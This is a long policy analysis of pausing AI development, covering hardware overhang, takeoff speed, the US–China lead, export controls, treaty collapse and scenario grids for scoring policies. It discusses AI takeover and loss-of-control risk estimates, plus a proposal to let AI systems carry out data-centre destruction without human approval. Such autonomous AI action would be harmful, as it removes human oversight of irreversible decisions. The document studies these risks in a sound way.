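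The equations probably overstate how easily a company could use a much larger stock of chips. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a company that went straight to a run ten times larger would probably waste some of its compute. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, data and skilled staff, which drive further progress. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, so progress is less likely to catch up completely afterwards.

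The effect of a pause depends on what companies may still do. The AI Futures Project suggests that a pause could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would preserve much of their revenue. Companies would still lose some experience of training at larger scales, but they would have money and a reason to keep buying chips.

The argument also assumes that a pause does not much reduce the supply of chips. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, and chip makers plan their factories around expected demand. If chip makers thought that companies would not train larger models for several years, they would probably invest less. Some researchers and investors would also leave the field, and some might not return.

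Suppose the prospect of a pause reduces compute growth from fourfold to twofold for the year of the pause, after which it returns to fourfold. Takeoff then lasts 14.4 months instead of 11.2, and ends 8.4 months late instead of 5.2. However, a one-year pause might reduce supply less than this, because lead times are long and many of the chips arriving during the pause would come from investments companies had already made. Customer demand would also continue. A pause that people expected to last five or ten years would reduce chip investment much more, and a pause that long is also when an overhang could otherwise grow largest.

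### Precedents in other technologies

Technologies have rarely caught up after an interruption. Among several hundred charts of technological progress, only the one for the land speed record clearly shows an outside event stopping progress and faster progress following. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the record, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for military aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the earlier trend before progress stopped again. The record had so little economic value that few people had invested much in it. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet-powered car much earlier.

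Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by rapid gains, but these happened because engineers reached the limits of one design and had to invent another. These examples show that progress can come in bursts, but not that lifting a rule causes them.

Supporters of nuclear deregulation, for example, do not expect a full catch-up. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules helped to reverse the trend. Supporters hope that deregulation could cut construction costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they expected a full overhang, with costs returning to the old trend, they would predict a fall of about a millionfold.

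The naval treaties between the world wars, sometimes suggested as another precedent, are weak evidence about the effect of ending a treaty. Countries limited their battleships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States later built aircraft carriers at great speed. But it was at war by then and would have built many ships anyway.

Governments also rarely remove restrictions all at once. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The next year, scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and they later relaxed some of them. This is closer to a gradually rising limit than to an abrupt end.

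These cases are a reason to doubt that rapid catch-up is the default, but they are weak evidence about AI. Governments have seldom stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving. AI chips are also unusual because a company can use them to serve customers during a pause and switch them to research afterwards, whereas jet engines could not be used in cars until someone built a new kind of car around them.

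### What the lost time is worth

The direct effect of a pause is to delay AI, and an overhang is a side effect, so someone who opposes a pause because of overhang needs to show that the side effect is larger. In the worked example, the pause lasts 12 months and shortens takeoff by 6.8 months, so it is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 months of pause. If only the second half of the capability range matters, the same pause shortens takeoff by 0.8 months, and a month of takeoff in that half would have to be worth about 15 months of pause to cancel the benefit.

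A pause is more valuable if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended, because some of the extra time is then certain. A hardware overhang cannot shorten takeoff by much if takeoff would have been very short anyway. It would do great harm only if takeoff would otherwise have been long enough to provide valuable time, and companies used the accumulated chips quickly enough to remove most of that time.

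An extra month during takeoff may be as useful as several months of pause beforehand, partly because people would know better by then which dangers were real. So a pause that ends before the critical period can do harm if it makes takeoff faster.

The harm from a pause depends on how much of the delay remains when takeoff begins. Suppose companies pause well before the Automated Coder and then catch up most of the way, so that it arrives three months late. With chip stocks growing fourfold a year, they enter takeoff with about 1.4 times as many chips as they would have had on the original date, and takeoff lasts about 16 months instead of 18. If they catch up completely before takeoff, it still lasts 18 months, but the pause gains no time overall. Neither outcome gives researchers more time during takeoff, which is the strongest reason to prefer a slowdown that continues through it.

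Speed may also affect the danger itself. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a more capable one. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the early model is fairly safe to keep running and the company later spends fewer months operating more dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the model the company keeps running is already dangerous.

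This result assumes that the danger of each step does not depend on how fast a company takes it. Supporters of the overhang argument would disagree, since they expect a rushed company to test its models less carefully and miss more warning signs. If they are right, the same pause could raise the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured how speed affects the danger of each step, so a planner should try both assumptions.

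### Racing to avoid an overhang

Even if a pause would make takeoff faster, speeding up AI development might not make it slower. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a fast takeoff does not require a stock of unused chips. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might be able to discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to run at very high speed. There may be plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. *If Anyone Builds It* also says that building more capable AI as early as possible does not itself teach developers how to align it.

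*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level. In this model, if companies reach that level by spending more, they have made less software progress by then, so more remains for AI researchers to find during takeoff. A pause in software research has a similar effect, because companies then need more hardware to reach the same level.

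In the model, takeoff's peak speed rises by about 10% if companies use up their room for extra investment three times as fast before takeoff. It more than doubles if the calculation includes the extra AI researchers that a larger training computer can run, so this deployment overhang accounts for most of the effect. Several of the model's values are somewhat arbitrary, which makes the direction of the result more informative than its size. One reader objected that the room for extra investment grows over time. Worldwide spending on AI chips was doubling every couple of years, so waiting would leave companies with more chips to move into their largest training runs.

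If Anyone Builds It also criticises Altman for using the overhang argument and then rushing to build far more computing hardware. His later actions do not show that the argument is wrong, and buying chips does not create an overhang if a company uses them for AI development as soon as they arrive. But more chips can speed up takeoff directly, and a later pause would start with a larger stock of them. Anyone who opposes a pause because they want a slow takeoff therefore also has a reason to limit growth in the number of chips.

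### When a treaty collapses

The overhang argument is strongest for a long international agreement that limits AI research but lets countries keep building data centres. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes such an agreement in a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China prevent a rapid intelligence explosion and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that if the deal broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even 100 times as much compute.

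Forethought calculates that compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the estimate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, it concludes that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year might take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. If speed instead rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, it would take about five weeks or four days. Both calculations assume increases in compute far larger than any that researchers have been able to study, and some experiments may take a minimum amount of time however many chips a company has.

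The agreement could also create an algorithmic overhang. Companies would have to publish their new methods, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once. Each country would know that the others could do this, so it might be tempted to break the agreement first.

The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Countries would make sure their rivals could destroy or disable any data centres built after the deal. If the deal failed, everyone would then go back to roughly the compute they had before it. In Plan A, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a major war. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival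 country.

Forethought doubts this would work. If an intelligence explosion could take less than two weeks, inspectors would have to detect cheating within days, and the other side would have to destroy the data centres before the cheater could defend them or copy its models elsewhere. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

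A government might therefore decide not to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Under the scenario's figures, China would also go from having about half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth, because stored chips reflect each country's share before the deal. China would have a reason to act only if it thought a fast intelligence explosion was worse than these losses. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy.

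How much this problem matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could not add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one, and the risk of extinction were 10%, a failed agreement could make things much worse. People who are relatively optimistic about AI therefore have more reason to worry about an overhang than people who expect disaster anyway.

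Forethought tentatively prefers to stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. Fewer chips would then be available if the agreement failed, so it would be easier to pause again. The disadvantages are that software is easier to steal than chips, and that getting more capability from better algorithms may be less safe than getting it from more compute. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot read. But governments could switch to building more data centres later if the software route looked too dangerous, and it would be much harder to persuade them to destroy data centres they had already built. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors also said that a version of the plan that restricts the supply of compute was competitive with the main one.

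The AI Futures Project considers destroying compute less important if the United States pauses alone. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year, so such a pause could not last long. If the number of chips grew fourfold in that year, American companies would restart with four times as many, not 100 times as many.

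## Estimating how a policy changes the number of leading projects

A policy can change the number of leading projects by slowing the leader or the followers, changing how much followers can copy, or merging several projects into one. For example, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to Anthropic, so the company could lose up to about four weeks against its American rivals, by Lifland's estimate. If the government imposed the same wait on every American company, they would stay in roughly the same order, but the country would lose ground to China.

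If projects learned nothing from one another, the arithmetic would be simple:

new lead = old lead + follower's delay − leader's delay

But followers copy the leader, so a policy that slows the leader also slows them, and the lead shrinks by less than this formula implies.

### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. Most published measurements are of a slightly different gap, the one between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

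The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be closer to the real gap.

None of these measurements covers models that companies keep to themselves. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, which would make the real lead larger. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) says that Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed, which would make the lead smaller. Still, every estimate is below the one-year mark that the Centre for Future Generations uses, so a planner would start in the "narrow lead" column.

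### How copying changes the arithmetic

Chinese companies copy American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They also use algorithms that American researchers discovered. At its normal pace, China would cover the gap in four to eight months. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would take about a year if American companies stopped advancing, which implies that China would move at only a third to two-thirds of its normal pace without further American advances to follow.

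A simple model extends this estimate to other policies. Let g be the lead, counted in months of progress at the leader's present pace, and suppose that:

follower's progress per month = r + k × g

The follower's own research contributes r to its pace, and copying contributes k × g, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. If the lead is steady at six months, the two must add up to the leader's pace, which is 1. If the follower would also take a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, r is about 0.2 and k is about 0.13. China's own research then accounts for a fifth of its present pace, and copying for the rest.

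The lead eventually settles at the point where both sides move at the same speed:

| Policy | Lead in months of progress at today's pace | How many months later the follower arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| China's own research slows by half | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Copying slows by half | 12 | 12 |
| The United States slows threefold | 1 | 3 |
| The United States slows threefold and copying slows by half | 2 | 6 |

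The last row shows why measuring a lead in calendar months can mislead. China still reaches each level of capability six months after the United States, but the difference between their best models is only a third as large as it is now.

A complete halt shrinks the lead fastest at the beginning, when there is most to copy. In this model, a three-month halt shortens the lead by 2.5 months and a six-month halt by 4.1 months. The lead gradually grows back after the halt because China has to rely on copying again, whereas without copying the loss would be permanent.

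The results are sensitive to the starting figures. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still one year, China's own research would supply 42% of its pace. That is faster than an American effort slowed to a third of its speed, so China would overtake it in a little over two years. The model also keeps r constant, although better AI would speed up China's own research too.

### Export controls

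The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in January 2025 that these controls would be the most important factor in whether the world had one leading power in AI or two. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and that several American companies would have them by 2026 or 2027. He argued that the world would be bipolar if China could get millions of chips too, and that otherwise the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time, and could use their AI to build better AI and make the lead last.

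Amodei did not think smuggling would close the gap. According to press reports, the Chinese company DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. He argued that smuggling on that scale can stay hidden, but that smuggling $100 billion worth of chips probably could not. He also denied that DeepSeek's cheap models showed the export controls had failed. One of them came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and its lower cost was in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs.

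404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that American and Chinese dominance are not the only choices. Amodei's unipolar world would also be unipolar only by country, because several American companies would still be racing one another.

The main counter-argument is that controls push China to make its own chips and find methods that need fewer chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept that its models may lag in the meantime. It would try to win by applying AI, for example in manufacturing.

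If this is right, the controls' effect on the number of leading projects depends on timelines. They would widen the American lead over the next few years and might narrow it in the mid-2030s. A planner who expects top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 can mostly ignore the later effect. A planner scoring a ten-year pause has to account for it, because the pause would give China time to build its chip industry.

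Anthropic replies that China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that better methods cannot replace compute, because researchers need compute to find those methods and gain more from them when they have more compute. The evidence that algorithmic gains grow with scale supports this argument. But Anthropic has an interest in the controls, since it competes with the Chinese companies they restrict.

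Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked like good evidence that efficient methods can make up for missing chips. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that it approached the best American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little compute. However, Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of using banned chips and distilling American models to build it. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, had used more of them in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 is evidence that companies can get around the chip controls, and it tells us little about how far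 efficient methods can make up for missing chips.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export controls this year. In January the government began to consider sales to China of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In November it tightened the rules on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said the new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

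According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to provide advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the work across several sites. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

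The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that, in the week the government announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. This shows that the rule changed one company's plans, but not how much compute Moonshot will lose overall, since it may find chips elsewhere. Earlier that month, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reported a deal for 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

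Suppose the rule cuts Chinese companies' research compute by a third. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, their own research slows by 18%. In the copying model, this lengthens a six-month lead by only about a week, because the lead shrinks mostly through copying. But distillation, a form of copying, needs chips too. If copying also slows by 18%, the lead grows by about seven weeks.

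Anthropic believes that stopping both distillation and illicit access to chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the copying model, a lead that long would require cutting copying by half to three-quarters. It would also put the world in the "clear lead" column, which chip controls alone probably would not do.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the United States to pace its AI companies even if China does not agree to pace its own. China might follow the example for its own safety. If it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing the lead. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they used the extra time to improve security, slowing down could leave them with a larger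 lead when it mattered most.

The size of a country's lead limits how much safety it can gain by slowing down. In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if takeoff runs at full speed and about 40% if the United States regulates risk while staying ahead of China. It estimates that one country slowing down alone can gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or decades.

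In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought), Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' lead in compute, about 9 to 1, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, so the United States would keep the economic and military benefits of its chips.

A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The American company could therefore match its rival's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. If it used twice as much compute on research as its rival, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, so it would still pull ahead.

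The calculation for deployment is similar. In this example, China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spends half a unit on research and one American company matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each match China's research, the ratio is 15 to 1. Parrack also argues that pacing might not reduce speed much, because accidents and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

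Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split the nine units equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project, enough to do research about 1.5 times as fast. If nine companies split them equally, the advantage would disappear. So the argument still works when China pools its compute if a few companies hold most of the American chips.

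Export controls might also fail while the United States is going slowly. The 9-to-1 ratio is partly a result of the controls, so a planner should not treat it as fixed when scoring a pacing policy. If it fell to 3 to 1, each of the four companies would have less compute than a pooled Chinese project. This is a reason to score pacing and export controls as a package, and to include a condition for speeding up if the ratio falls.

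The last danger is that the United States accidentally lets China pull ahead. Parrack's estimate suggests that the United States could catch up, since a company that does research 1.9 times as fast would overcome a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But the estimate assumes that both countries' AI is equally capable. If better AI made China's research twice as fast, that would cancel the American advantage in chips. The United States could therefore recover more easily from falling behind before takeoff than during it.

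### How long a paused leader stays ahead

If a pause lasts several years, actors with far fewer chips can also catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, works through the arithmetic in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.

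An actor with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's level once the requirement has fallen tenfold. In general:

time to parity = halving time × log₂(leader's compute / follower's compute)

A tenfold fall takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, and a hundredfold fall takes 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means halving every six months:

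| Time for required compute to halve | Parity with 10% of the compute | Parity with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

The calculation assumes that the smaller actor starts with methods as good as the leader's and trains with all the compute it has. It is most useful for estimating how long governments could stop a secret project from matching the frontier, and less useful for China as a whole. A 9-to-1 compute ratio would give a lag of about 25 months, but China is already much closer to the frontier than its share of compute suggests, so the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is better.

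Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on it and they have less compute for experiments. Small projects might also gain less from each improvement. Forethought estimated that efficiency would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed small. At that rate, an actor with 10% of the compute would need 43 months to make up the difference. Governments could also lower the amount of compute they allow without inspection as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, they would have to halve the limit just as often.

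The time would also be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms, or if a secret project stole methods or gathered more chips. An actor starting with 10% would need only 16 months if its compute doubled every year. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

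In a scenario grid, a long pause therefore shrinks the gap between the first two countries and also lets other actors catch up. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, actors with a tenth of the leader's compute catch up after about two years, and those with a hundredth after about four and a half. A world with one clear leader can then become one with dozens of actors near the front, unless the pause also limits research and chips elsewhere.

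### Why expecting a race helps cause one

Estimates of how rivals will respond to a policy can change how those rivals respond. Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

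In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. To see what follows, suppose your government values a world that it leads at 1, a world that its rival leads at 0.4, shared leadership at 0.7, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected values for your country are then:

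| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Your government does better if it matches its rival, whether the rival goes slowly or rushes. With these values, it should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to do so. A planner who persuades it that the chance is only 40% gives it a reason to rush, which then gives the rival a reason to rush too.

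A credible promise may not always be enough. Carlsmith points out that a government that does not believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement. But a grid that treats "China races" as fixed leaves out one of the main things an offer of restraint could change.

### One project or several

How governments enforce an agreement can also change the number of projects. Within one country, a regulator can approve or stop AI projects without running any itself, as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Carlsmith thinks this is much harder between rival countries. Inspectors may need to see how a new model works to judge whether it is safe, and the United States would assume that any inspector with ties to China would pass on what they learned.

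That leaves governments with awkward choices. They can share their methods, which cancels the leader's advantage, or join a single international project, or one country can become strong enough to impose limits on the others. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that the last two options would put too much power in one place. Enforcing limits on algorithmic research could also require very intrusive surveillance. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting end dates and requiring transparency. He also notes that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too.

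Some proposals would centralise development in the West before any agreement with China. A single Western project would end the race between American companies, so their managers would no longer have to choose between safety and keeping up. It would also address the worry that China might pool its chips while America did not. If four equal companies merged, the new project would have four times the compute each had before and could do research about twice as fast. It could use some of its larger lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

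But the merged project might use the extra compute to go faster instead. Merging would also remove the competitors that could limit the project's power, and if the government ran it, the government would be both developing AI and deciding whether it was safe. Anyone who broke into the project could steal the best work of all the former companies. And China might see the merger as preparation for a race, which would make China less likely to go slowly.

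Most of the safety benefit of a merger may be available without one. Domestic regulation can slow all American companies together without combining them, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government that took the danger seriously could enforce such regulation. The case for a single project is stronger if the main aim is to increase the lead over China.

### Letting others catch up on purpose

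By contrast, *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a slowdown agreement under which countries make all AI research public. Trailing projects would no longer have to steal or reconstruct the leader's methods, so differences in capability would depend mainly on compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the countries would also use part of the extra time to spread the technology's power widely.

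The plan gives up the American lead in methods because openness has other benefits. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, lets more people work on safety research, and gives companies less reason to look for better methods, since they would have to share them. The AI Futures Project is less keen on the United States publishing all its research without a deal, though it says its view depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

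In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which far more than two countries could then build. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The first reader would have preferred to restrict new methods to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A third reader pointed out that both governments would then know any dangerous method and could use it in secret. Secrecy would limit the number of projects to two, but those two might still race.

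Plan A's large stock of legal chips offers some protection against secret projects. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage if everyone else had far more, but it might put its owner in the lead if countries had dismantled most of the chip industry. A planner has to weigh this protection against the faster takeoff that the legal chips could allow if the agreement failed.

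Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the agreement would hold, because inspections can show whether a country is complying but don't give it a reason to keep complying when its relative power changes. Carlsmith likewise expects the leading country's security officials to resist sharing the methods behind its most powerful technology. Plan A therefore depends on the United States accepting a more even balance of power at the start and on both countries accepting whatever balance develops later.

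### How polarity changes speed

The number of leading projects affects how fast they develop AI. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese companies are nearly tied, they feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A policy that slows the leader shrinks its lead, and can therefore weaken political support for the policy.

Suppose the United States adopts a research compute cap that slows its progress to one-third speed, and plans to keep it for two years. If the cap lasted that long, it would delay AI by 16 months. But suppose the government will lift it as soon as the US lead falls below three months of progress at today's pace. In the copying model, a six-month lead falls that far in about seven months, so the cap delays AI by less than five months. If the United States also halves copying from the day the cap starts, the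 cap lasts 21 months and delays AI by 14 months.

A planner who scored only the cap would therefore overestimate its delay, and one who scored only the measures against copying would miss their effect on how long the cap could last. The lead at which a government would drop the cap is a political judgement, so the planner should try several values. If the government would accept a lead as small as two months, the cap alone would last about 12 months.

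A large lead does not guarantee a slow takeoff either. Amodei hoped that the United States could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI, which would mean moving quickly while ahead. American companies might also keep racing one another after China had fallen far behind. If each country tries to build a lead so that it can slow down later, these efforts speed up AI development, and Carlsmith warns that the winner may gain very little time.

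## Rebuilding the grid so that policies can change its cells

A planner who has estimated how a policy changes timelines, takeoff speed and polarity needs a grid that incorporates those estimates. The planner can build one in four ways: replace the axes with causes the policy does not affect, record how each policy moves the world between cells, draw a map of causes and add policies to it, or write scenarios without policies and add the policies as a separate layer.

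### Replacing the axes with their causes

A research compute cap changes how long takeoff lasts but not how strongly research speed responds to compute, so the planner can use that response as an axis of the grid and calculate the length of takeoff under each policy. Suppose takeoff would last six months without a policy, and a cap cuts a company's research share from 64% to 15%. The earlier formula for cuts in compute then gives a takeoff of about 15 months if quadrupling compute makes algorithmic research 1.4 times as fast, and about 21 months if quadrupling compute makes it 2.8 times as fast.

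To rebuild a whole grid this way, the planner would:

1. List what determines each endogenous axis.
2. Trace those causes back to ones that would be the same under every policy being compared.
3. Choose a few values for each cause, and use a model to calculate timelines, takeoff speed and the lead under each policy.
4. Score the results.

This meets Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts. Planners also work this way in robust decision making, a method for choosing policies when nobody can agree on the probabilities. They separate outside uncertainties from the policy levers they control, and use a model to combine the two. *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) describes how climate researchers can use the method. Researchers test each policy in many different futures, find the conditions in which it does badly,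 and look for policies that do well, or cause little regret, across a wide range of futures.

In work on risk ceilings and deadlines, Gan applies the same idea to AI and asks whether a government can keep two promises at once. The first is to keep the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a monthly ceiling. The second is that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might catch up in that time.

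The unknown axis is the productivity of safety research, or how much danger each month of research removes. The length of takeoff is a result. The table shows the longest delay to any milestone under two kinds of rule, with productivity measured against Gan's standard value, the "fitted" one:

| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of compute for research, safety and customers | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
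| Risk ceiling | 12 months | 25 months | 52 months |

Fixed shares make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. In Gan's example of such a rule, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because companies spend longer operating dangerous models. With a ceiling, the danger is limited but the dates are uncertain. A grid with a "slow takeoff" column would not show this difference.

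To see whether a policy can keep both promises, Gan compares the time safety research needs with the time available. The ceiling on the hazard from three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or about a 5% chance of catastrophe each month. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 for delay. Since 17.2 / 30 is about 0.57, no policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value.

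A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no compute for developing AI. Gan therefore describes a policy in which a company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then replays its original path with an eighth of its compute and keeps the rest on safety. Under this policy, both promises hold if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

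At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If the government could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%.

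All these figures rest on judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the one-year deadline and a guess that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a one-year pause and calculates the fitted productivity from the 40%. If regulation cut the risk only to 55%, the same equations and ceiling would give a minimum of more than 25 months instead of 17.2. The 75% matters less to the feasibility test. When Gan repeats the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity does not change.

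Replacing the axes does not work if the new axis also depends on policy. Amodei believes safety researchers can do much more with current models than they could with older ones, so a policy that changes how capable AI is may also change their productivity. Gan's solution is to put the part that depends on capability into the model and keep only an unknown multiplier as the axis. But the model still takes the growth of compute and the rival's behaviour as given, so it cannot score a policy that works by changing either.

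The new axis may also be harder to estimate than the old one, because many people have forecast timelines but nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. A planner who will not assign probabilities to that productivity can compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one for each value of the axis. In a companion paper, Gan tests fixed ways of dividing compute by their largest regret. Choosing a fixed division before knowing how well safety research works leads to little regret, unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

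### Giving each policy a transition table

A planner may have to keep the old axes because colleagues already think in terms of "short timelines" and "fast takeoff". In that case, the planner can make a transition table for each policy. Its rows are the cells the world could be in without the policy, and its columns are the cells the world could be in with it. Each entry is the probability that the policy moves the world from the row's cell to the column's cell, so every row adds up to 1.

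If P₀(s) is the baseline probability of cell s, and Tₐ(s, t) is the probability that policy a moves the world from s to t, then:

Pₐ(t) = Σ P₀(s) × Tₐ(s, t)

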